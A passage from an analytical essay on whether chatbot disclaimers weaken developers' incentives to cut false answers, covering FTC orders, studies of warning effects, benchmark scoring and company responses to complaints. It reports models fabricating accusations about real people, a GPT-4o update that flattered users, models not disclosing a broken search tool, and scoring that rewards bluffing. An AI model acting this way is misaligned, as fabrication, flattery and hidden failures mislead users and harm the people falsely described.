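If enacted, the bill would cover lawsuits filed afterwards even when the harm came earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. That would help existing victims but would not change past design decisions. In August 2026, the *AI LEAD Act* page on the bill tracker PolicyRisk still listed the bill as introduced, and there is no sign that either chamber has passed it since.

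### Fine print and advertising claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, first looks at what the company claimed. Under its 1983 policy on deception, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, and accurate text may not correct a false headline because many people read only the headline. The Munich court later applied similar reasoning to people who read only the beginning of an AI Overview. The FTC's guidance on online advertising is stricter about disclosures that contradict a claim, because a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one.

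The FTC applied its approach to an AI product in a case against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In February 2025, the FTC finalised an order that required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers of the service's limitations. The order also bars DoNotPay from claiming that the service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. DoNotPay did not admit wrongdoing.

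Another 2025 FTC order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The company had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the agency, the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. A notice that the detector could make mistakes would have been true, but it would not have made the 98% claim accurate.

These orders regulate what a company claims, so a developer can comply by claiming less. If a developer never suggested that its chatbot was good at law, it breaks no advertising rule when the chatbot fabricates court cases. The sums involved in these orders are also small, and the FTC's willingness to pursue them varies with its leadership. In December 2025, the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

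However, a developer that claims less can lose business when customers choose a model for its accuracy. Suppose a developer could win $12 million of business by advertising a low error rate, but would have evidence for that claim only after making the $10 million fix from the running example. The fix would then pay for itself even if a disclaimer defeated every lawsuit. The rule works only for claims specific enough to test, so developers that describe their models as "helpful" have little to prove.

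## Whether users read and heed accuracy warnings

An accuracy warning can prevent harm only if a user sees it, doubts the answer because of it, checks the answer and finds the error. If half of the users who reached each step completed it, the warning would lead users to catch about 6% of false answers (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Nearly all of them measured whether people relied on an answer, but far fewer measured whether people doubted it or tried to check it. So when a study finds that a warning made no difference, we usually can't tell at what point the warning failed. Of the interventions reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

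### Seeing the warning

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers chose to open the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Since finding terms to compare online takes so little time, Bakos and colleagues concluded that the effort of reading and understanding them deterred shoppers.

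Their finding undermines a common defence of standard terms, the informed-minority hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a few careful readers protect everyone, because a company that wants their business has to offer decent terms to all its customers. One or two shoppers in 1,000 are probably too few to have that effect. A careful reader who compared the six chatbot services that Pandit and colleagues examined would also have found no promise of accuracy from any of them.

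Showing people the terms at sign-up doesn't help much either. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 people join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and about 98% missed the clause.

The line under the chat box is short and always visible, so far more people must have read it at least once, but its repetition is a weakness. The closest comparison is research on security notifications, such as browser alerts about malware. According to the summary in *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies found that people dismiss these notifications more often than they should. Some researchers blame habituation, in which people respond less to something the more they encounter it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that varying a warning's appearance slows habituation.

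A chat disclaimer normally appears in the same words and the same place every day, and users don't have to click anything to continue. Habituation should therefore be at least as strong as it is for browser alerts, which interrupt people. This is an inference from browser alerts, since no study seems to have tracked users' attention to a chat disclaimer over months.

Moving the disclaimer or making it bolder may not achieve much. For *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer. Placement had no statistically significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This is weak evidence because it comes from a high-school student's small survey. People also rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer,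 compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. People's own reports of whether a warning affected them are evidently unreliable, which is a reason for caution in larger surveys too.

In *The No-Reading Problem*, Ayres and Schwartz (2014) propose that, because consumers' attention is scarce, sellers should use a standard warning box for only the unfavourable terms that consumers don't already expect, with the most important at the top. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would be a weak candidate for this box because most users already expect mistakes, whereas a $100 liability cap would be a much stronger candidate.

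### Knowing that models err and doubting an answer

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. In May 2025, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, though a third of those said it had happened only rarely. These users had little need of a disclaimer to learn that chatbots make mistakes. Yet when asked whether they assumed an answer was accurate until proven otherwise, respondents were, on average, almost exactly neutral.

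There is nothing contradictory about knowing that models err and believing the answer on the screen. A warning gives a reason to doubt a particular answer only if it appears more often with false answers than with true ones. In terms of the odds that an answer is false, the rule is

odds after the warning = odds before × (share of false answers that carry it ÷ share of true answers that carry it)

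A blanket disclaimer accompanies every answer, so both shares are 100%, their ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. In the running example, with 1,000 damaging falsehoods among ten million answers, the odds are 1 to 9,999 both before and after the user reads the disclaimer.

The specific warnings in the same example accompanied 800 of the 1,000 falsehoods but only 99,200 of the 9,999,000 other answers. The ratio is 80% divided by about 1%, or roughly 81, and the odds that a flagged answer is false rise to 1 to 124. A blanket disclaimer can still inform a newcomer who believed that chatbots never err by correcting the odds that person started with, but it can do this only once.

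Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people in ordinary, cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. A model's fabrication may not raise doubts, since it can be as fluent and confident as a correct answer. Fred Riehl, the journalist in the Walters case, had an advantage in spotting one because he knew the subject.

In an experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong. One question was about the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, while the wrong one gave 500 mg and allowed up to 7,400 mg a day. The other questions were about a simple physics calculation and caring for a snake plant.

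On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of the correct answers at 3.78 on average and the wrong ones at 3.63. They could tell the two apart a little, but not nearly well enough to protect themselves from the wrong ones. Both labetalol answers ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional. People trusted the medical answers somewhat less than the others, but that could be because of the subject rather than the advice.

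In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with older models, including GPT-3.5. Their 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their estimates tended to be too high when they saw the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

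Making people wary of AI in general may not keep them from being influenced by specific false claims. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's overall trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they then read.

Doctors with much more preparation were also misled. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions given to one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial didn't compare trained doctors with untrained ones, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect them.

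### How often people check

Surveys differ widely on how often people say they check chatbots' answers. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 1.4% of the 1,000 respondents said they always did, 3.9% said they never did, and the rest said they sometimes did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they verified every time and about half said they checked selectively. The two groups answered different questions, but a gap this large suggests that people's claims to always check are unreliable.

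People's on-screen behavior is more informative. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to share them. It found that when a Google search in March 2025 produced an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits.

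Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The comparison is imperfect because Google doesn't show summaries at random. Simple questions may be more likely to get one, and people may have less need to click after asking them. This affects the difference between 8% and 15% more than the 1%, which is simply how often people opened the sources. In some of the remaining 99% of cases, people will have checked another way or had no reason to care. Even so, the figure weakens Google's argument in Munich that users can check an AI Overview by following its links.

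People seldom open sources even when asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) told 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine chatbots and evaluate their accuracy. The students checked references most often with ChatGPT, where they clicked on about 12% and hovered over about 22%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. Twelve students are too few to make the percentages reliable, but the task should have encouraged more checking than everyday use does.

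Users can also check an answer by questioning the chatbot. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 real chatbot answers together with the users' next messages. Of the qualifying answers, 31.9% attributed claims to a source in some general way, but only 1.33% contained a web address, so users often had no link to open. Users were more likely to check or challenge answers that expressed uncertainty, and the association was slightly stronger for checking. This association may not be causal, because models are more likely to hedge on difficult questions, which users might have checked anyway.

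Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which 77 people used a model to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The researchers had added plausible misinformation to the model's answers. Participants who relied on it too heavily often copied whole paragraphs, and they accepted false information even when they hesitated over it. Users who check an answer can still miss the error, so Blanchard and colleagues recommend that researchers record attempted and successful checks separately.

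### Experiments with a standing disclaimer

Only a randomised comparison can separate a disclaimer's effect from the habits of the people who see it. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran one with 186 fourth-year medical students, using OpenAI's own wording. Each student diagnosed three cases and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Half of them also saw a prominent notice reading "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

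The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The sample was fairly small, and the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a substantial effect in either direction (odds ratio 1.09, 95% CI 0.46 to 2.59). The students also gave the advice little weight to begin with, so there was less reliance for the warning to reduce. The researchers had written the cases to fit both diagnoses, so the trial measured whether people took advice, not whether they caught errors.

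The best evidence in favour of a disclaimer comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In this study, 400 people were given two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. They answered alone, saw right or wrong advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. A second group saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, a third got advice that only implied the answer, and a control group got plain advice.

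The researchers counted only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's. On the logic questions, people without a warning followed right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice (66% versus 56% of the time). With the disclaimer, the figures were 71% and 44%.

The table applies these rates to a hypothetical user who disagrees with a model 1,000 times. The model is right in 900 of those cases and wrong in 100.

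| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right answers accepted, out of 900 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 594 | 56 |
| With the disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 639 | 44 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 468 | 38 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 522 | 37 |

With highlighting, this user avoids 18 wrong answers but also misses 126 right ones, so highlighting mostly makes people more distrustful. The disclaimer does better on both counts, so it appears to help people tell right advice from wrong. Bo and colleagues measure this by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Someone who couldn't tell the two apart would have a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer, a statistically significant difference (p =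 0.04).

This result warrants some caution. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the same ratio when people estimated the jars' contents, nor did it significantly change how many logic questions people ultimately got right. A p-value close to the usual threshold of 0.05 is also easier to get by chance when researchers run many comparisons.

The conditions also favoured the reminder. It was part of the advice, where participants could hardly miss it, and they had already committed to an answer of their own. They saw it four times at most. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as users become desensitised, and suggest that a standing disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users. They also cite an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. A general warning might therefore help in a tutoring program that students open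 twice a term, but not in a chatbot they use every day.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether people check claims, because Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources. Participants could respond to the reminder only by thinking again, which can expose a bad argument but can't show whether a stranger embezzled money.

### Warnings about particular answers

Experiments suggest that people do respond to specific warnings, but not strongly, and that much depends on how good the warnings are.

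In an early experiment on hedges, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

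Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its answer. When explanations sounded unsure for low-probability answers and sure for high-probability ones, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A blanket disclaimer can't deliver this second improvement, but the method requires internal confidence that is a reasonable guide to the truth.

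Warren and colleagues tested labels that carried no information about correctness by marking answers as high or low confidence at random. People rated answers marked low at 3.62 for accuracy and those marked high at 3.77, and the low-confidence label lowered ratings of right and wrong answers alike. So people trusted the label to a modest extent rather than examining the answers more closely. A label that mainly accompanied wrong answers would lower trust mostly in those answers, while one applied carelessly would also lower trust in right ones.

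People also disagree about what a confidence label means. Of the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. The label was intended to guide checking, but one user thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

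Warnings can also cover a kind of question instead of a single answer. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found that descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task, according to a review by Blanchard and colleagues. A developer that knows which subjects its model often gets wrong could use such warnings even if the model is poor at judging individual answers. However, no study in the review compared a risky subject with a safe one in the same experiment, so it is unclear how much people adjust their scrutiny to the subject.

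Sources can also help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers to them. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. But people outside the laboratory hardly ever open sources, judging by Pew's 1% figure.

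The most realistic test of specific warnings took place in people's ordinary conversations. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension in which a second model checked each answer from ChatGPT or Claude and flagged problems such as possible fabrication, overconfidence or flattery. The extension recorded its flags for a week without showing them to the 45 participants, then displayed them in the second week.

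Nearly everyone liked it, and 44 of the 45 agreed that it had made them more aware of potential harms. Their behaviour changed much less. In their next message, users challenged, fact-checked or requested sources for 8.7% of the flagged answers in the first week and 10.8% in the second, when they could see the flags. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers couldn't observe checks made outside the chat, and there was no control group, so other changes between the two weeks might have hidden an effect or created one.

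Some participants also found the absence of a flag reassuring, and one felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged." This is a drawback of specific warnings, because a user who relies on them will be less careful with errors the warnings miss. A blanket disclaimer avoids this problem because it applies to every response.

Selective flags may still be worthwhile despite this drawback. In the running example, suppose users check 10.8% of the 100,000 flagged answers and no others, and that checking a false answer always exposes the falsehood. They would catch about 86 of the 1,000 falsehoods with 10,800 checks. If users under a blanket disclaimer check 5% of all answers, they would catch 50 with 500,000 checks. But the flags in this example cover only 1% of answers. The extension flagged 44% of answers in the second week, although not all for factual problems, and users rated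 a third of the visible flags they assessed as unhelpful. When flags are that common, much of the advantage over a blanket disclaimer disappears.

The study may also have had a more lasting effect. Two to three weeks after it ended, 26 of the 45 participants said they verified answers more than before, at least when using a chatbot without the extension. They particularly mentioned medical, financial and other consequential questions. These are self-reports from paid participants, and the extension's logs don't cover that period. Still, a week of concrete examples might teach people more about when to doubt a chatbot than years of seeing the same general notice.

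### The decline of medical disclaimers

Blanket notices have stayed, but more specific warnings in models' medical answers have become rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) found medical disclaimers, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor, in 26.3% of answers to health questions from 2022 models but in only 0.97% of those from 2025 models. When models interpreted medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

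Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want medical disclaimers to be compulsory, with wording that reflects the severity of the case. The experiments only partly support that remedy. The same disclaimer on every medical answer would soon have the same weakness as the line under the chat box, although it would be specific to medicine. More urgent wording for more serious symptoms would be much closer to a specific warning, and more likely to change what people do.

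The figures don't show why the disclaimers disappeared. Models became more accurate over those years, which could justify fewer warnings. Developers may also have found that users disliked the warnings, since Evans and colleagues predicted that constant caveats would irritate people. That dislike could lead developers to remove even the hedges that users need, because users notice an annoying caveat immediately but may never notice a false answer.

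The change also leaves the developer's legal position largely unchanged. The terms of use still advise users to verify what they read, and the short notice is still on the screen, but the reminder is gone from the text that people were actually reading. Scott Winters's lawyers allege that something similar happened in his conversations with ChatGPT.

### After the user finds an error

Warnings might also affect how people react when they learn that an answer was wrong. After collecting the first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale when the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong. Participants who had seen a low-confidence label lost less trust on average than those who had seen a high-confidence one, having been more doubtful to start with. But the type of indicator they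 had seen, if any, made no significant difference to their final trust in the chatbot.

An error that users discover therefore seems to damage a chatbot's reputation whether or not the chatbot indicated its confidence or cited a source. This gives some support to the idea that customers will hold developers accountable for errors, but the experiment did not include a blanket disclaimer. The researchers also told everyone which answers were wrong, which removed the main obstacle. Real users have to find errors themselves, and the evidence on checking suggests that they often won't.

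Disclaimers may discourage complaints even from users who never read them. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found in four studies that consumers tended to feel bound by fine print they had not read, even after discovering that the seller had deceived them. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot's disclaimer is usually true and involves no fraud. But a user who loses money over a false answer, and then finds a clause making users responsible for checking, may well decide that it was their own fault. If so, the developer avoids a claim and never hears about the error.

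## What moves developers to reduce false answers

Users notice and report only some of a model's errors, so developers rely heavily on tests to measure its accuracy. Developers also train models and choose between versions partly based on test scores, so a test that rewards guessing can encourage fabrication, whatever courts decide about disclaimers.

### Tests that reward guessing

In most tests, a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam in which students lose nothing by bluffing. A student who is only 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by writing it down, and nothing by leaving it blank.

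The paper's four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The paper traces such errors to the first stage of training, on a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, the paper predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Details about private citizens such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen often appear that rarely.

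Later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but under the usual scoring it loses points by doing so. Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right would then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 of a point on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. At exactly 75% it would break even.

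The scoring method can reverse how models rank. When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. If only correct answers count, o4-mini wins by 24 points to 22, despite making almost three times as many errors. If each wrong answer loses three points, o4-mini scores −201 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −56.

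Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks. Nine of them, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but admitting ignorance might still score lower than a passable answer containing a fabrication. They argue that adding one more test for fabrication won't help much, because a model that admits ignorance would still score worse on all the others.

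Testers have since moved part of the way. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The firm also runs a legal benchmark with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. That benchmark now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work is otherwise perfect. This discourages a model from adding an invented case to good work, but not from bluffing on a task it would have failed anyway, since failure also scores zero. Artificial Analysis still lists Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, two of the nine.

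The paper discusses which behaviour is rewarded, but does not test whether developers would respond to different scoring. A developer can already penalise wrong answers in its own training, however public tests score them. But if customers choose models by their rankings, a developer that does this may lose business to one that doesn't.

Legal liability works much like a penalty for wrong answers. In the earlier hypothetical, a harmful false answer had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a $50,000 claim, so each one cost the developer 50 cents on average. If an answer brings in ten cents and a refusal brings in nothing, answering is profitable only when the model is more than 80% sure. A disclaimer that defeats four out of five claims cuts the average cost to ten cents, which makes answering profitable however unsure the model is. Developers don't calculate a threshold for each answer,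 and unhappy customers add to the cost of an error. Still, if disclaimers do weaken incentives, the first effect is likely to be that models guess more readily.

### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis publishes each model's score and the percentage of questions it answered correctly. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from an earlier edition of the test, *AA-Omniscience*, and those for GPT-5.5 come from an even older Artificial Analysis ranking.

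| Model, at its highest listed setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score | Score if a wrong answer cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 43 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score of any model on the current edition. Yet when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 57% of the time (12 out of 21), which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. GPT-5.5's rate was about 86%.

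Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so at most 4% of its answers to the whole test can be wrong. It scores below the leading Claude models, so it can't be getting more than about two-thirds of the questions right, and it must decline or only partly answer most of the rest. With a three-point penalty, it would overtake Claude Fable 5.2 as long as it got about half of the questions right. A user would be better off with Gemini, the more cautious model, when asking whether a neighbour has a criminal record, but might prefer Claude when preparing for a quiz.

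Google and Anthropic both use blanket disclaimers and can be sued in the same courts, but their models behave very differently when they lack the information to answer a question. Developers evidently still have a good deal of choice when they use a disclaimer. This comparison can't rule out that both companies would choose more caution without one.

A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself. In the earlier edition, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, though it is far too small to store many facts. It presumably declined to answer almost every question.

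A developer can also make a new model less cautious than the old one. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had no sources to consult. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the related Claude Fable 5 had ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

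Obscure facts remain much harder. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes questions in 12 languages based on Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. The model answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time. That was the lowest error rate of the models compared, but it depended on the model often declining to answer. Questions about private people are probably more like these than like ordinary trivia.

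OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different kind of test, built from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. It reports that Astra does both much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use.

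Another of OpenAI's tests resembles the Walters case, in which ChatGPT claimed to have read a document it could not open. The test gives a model a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. At the highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of failing to mention the broken tool was ten times Astra's. Telling the user that the search failed is a specific warning, and OpenAI made these warnings more common without changing its general notice.

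Developers' own figures warrant some caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) cites OpenAI's note that its published scores are the maximum at any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that rerunning tests under different conditions is "better for their marketing", and that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the test.

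### Progress alongside unchanged disclaimers

Developers kept their disclaimers while the top score on AA-Omniscience rose. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later the top score was 67, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in October 2026, which lowered most models' scores.

This is strong evidence against the most extreme version of the first position, that a disclaimer leaves developers with no reason to improve. It is much weaker evidence on whether a disclaimer slows them down. All the large developers use one, so there is no similar company without one to compare their progress with. Errors might have fallen faster if courts had ignored the disclaimers from the start.

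Much of the progress may also be a by-product of making models more capable. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, right answers rose by 12 percentage points and wrong answers fell by the same amount, while the share of questions declined or only partly answered stayed at about 9%. This improvement seems to come mainly from broader knowledge. The newer model was also somewhat better at holding back when it couldn't answer correctly, avoiding a wrong answer on 43% of those questions, up from 27%. These comparisons are rough because the two models took different editions of the test.

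Developers want more knowledgeable models for many reasons unrelated to libel. They have less incentive to make models decline to answer, since declining makes a product look less capable and brings in no obvious revenue. The hallucination rate is therefore a better place to look for a disclaimer's effect than overall accuracy.

Accuracy has also got worse at times. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, the company's test about public figures. The smaller o4-mini hallucinated on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI's notice to users was in place before and after, so it can't explain either this setback or the later progress. OpenAI released both new models anyway, which suggests that errors about people were not enough to stop it from releasing models that did well on other tests.

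### What companies did after complaints

When an individual complaint puts pressure on a company, it can make the model more accurate, or it can block the false statement and leave the model unchanged. Either response can lead the model to decline to answer. Declining is a sign of greater reliability when the model does it because it has too little information, but not when a filter recognises a name.

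By late 2024, ChatGPT would stop mid-answer with an error message when certain names came up, including those of at least two people who had complained publicly about its false statements. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, found that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Blocking their names protected both men from further false claims but didn't stop ChatGPT from making them about other people.

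Google's response to Senator Marsha Blackburn was quicker and broader. On 30 October 2025, Blackburn wrote to the company's chief executive about Gemma, a family of small models that Google offers mainly to software developers. When asked whether anyone had accused the senator of rape, Gemma had made up an accusation by a state trooper and supplied links that didn't support it. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models, and said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions.

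The withdrawal reduced the number of people likely to see Gemma's fabrications, but it didn't make the model fabricate less, and developers could still reach it through Google's programming interface. It may have been a sensible step anyway, because a small model with no access to search is a poor source of facts about people. It also did more than a disclaimer could, because people can ignore a disclaimer and keep using the chat window.

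The two Munich publishers waited longer for a change. According to LG München I, they said that a search eight days after their first complaint still produced an AI Overview with similar main points. By the time of the judgment, new overviews had replaced it and distinguished the shop from the dubious company.

This looks like the best outcome of the three, because the new text corrected the confusion rather than just hiding it. But it's unclear whether the complaint caused the change. Google attributed it to a revision through machine learning and argued that this met its duty to check. The judges found that Google had not compared the overview with its sources even after the publishers complained. If they were right, the improvement may have been partly luck.

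Starbuck said in his complaint against Meta that the company had stopped its chatbot from discussing him in written answers, which is another form of name blocking. His dispute ended differently from the others, with a settlement that made him an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI, a role that isn't aimed at preventing invented criminal records.

| Complaint | Company's response | Effect on accuracy |
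|---|---|---|
| Hood and Turley (ChatGPT) | Blocked the names | None; suppressed true statements too |
| Blackburn (Gemma) | Withdrew the model from one website | None in the model; fewer people likely to see errors |
| Munich publishers (AI Overview) | Text changed after the complaint; cause disputed | Better answer, but no assurance that it would last |
| Starbuck (Meta AI) | Blocked the name, according to his complaint; later made him an adviser | None known |
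| Conversations flagged by users (ChatGPT) | Used them to test new models | Fewer errors of many kinds |

The complaints that led to general improvements came from ordinary users who flagged errors with a button. OpenAI uses a test set built from these reports to evaluate every new model. A company can respond to a lawyer's letter about one person with much less work, by blocking that person's name. User reports also miss some errors, because users can flag only those they notice, and a third party who never sees the conversation can't flag anything.

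Google also acted within days for a senator, while the publishers waited three weeks and then received a request for more information. These are only two cases, and taking down a minor website feature is easier than changing Search. But the contrast fits the car studies that Polinsky and Shavell reviewed, in which publicity and regulators did more than lawsuits to make manufacturers fix safety problems.

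### Customers who pay for accuracy

Developers evidently believe that accuracy attracts customers. In its August 2025 launch announcement for GPT-5, OpenAI advertised that the model's answers with web search were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. OpenAI probably would have left this figure out if it thought customers didn't care about accuracy.

Business customers have the strongest reason to care about false answers, because they often pay for the errors. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, nearly a third of respondents reported negative consequences from inaccurate AI. A month earlier, the consulting firm Deloitte had agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited works that didn't exist, and Deloitte had used an OpenAI model in preparing it. Deloitte bore the loss as the deployer, but a firm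 that has been through this is likely to examine the next model it buys more closely.

Such firms can also check how accurate models are more easily than they could in 2025. A law firm can now look up how models perform on a benchmark that gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, which is information no disclaimer provides. Because of tests like this, developers can lose business over errors that individual customers would never have discovered.

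Consumer demand is less dependable. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company later said that trial users had seemed to like the new version and that it had probably given too much weight to thumbs-up ratings. Users who reward agreeable answers can push a developer away from accurate ones, and may not realise it.

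None of this evidence measures what accuracy is worth in dollars, so the $6 million of business in the running example remains an assumption. Developers could settle this by publishing how subscriptions and renewals change when one version of a model makes fewer errors than another, but they have little reason to share that with competitors.

### What insurers exclude and what they measure

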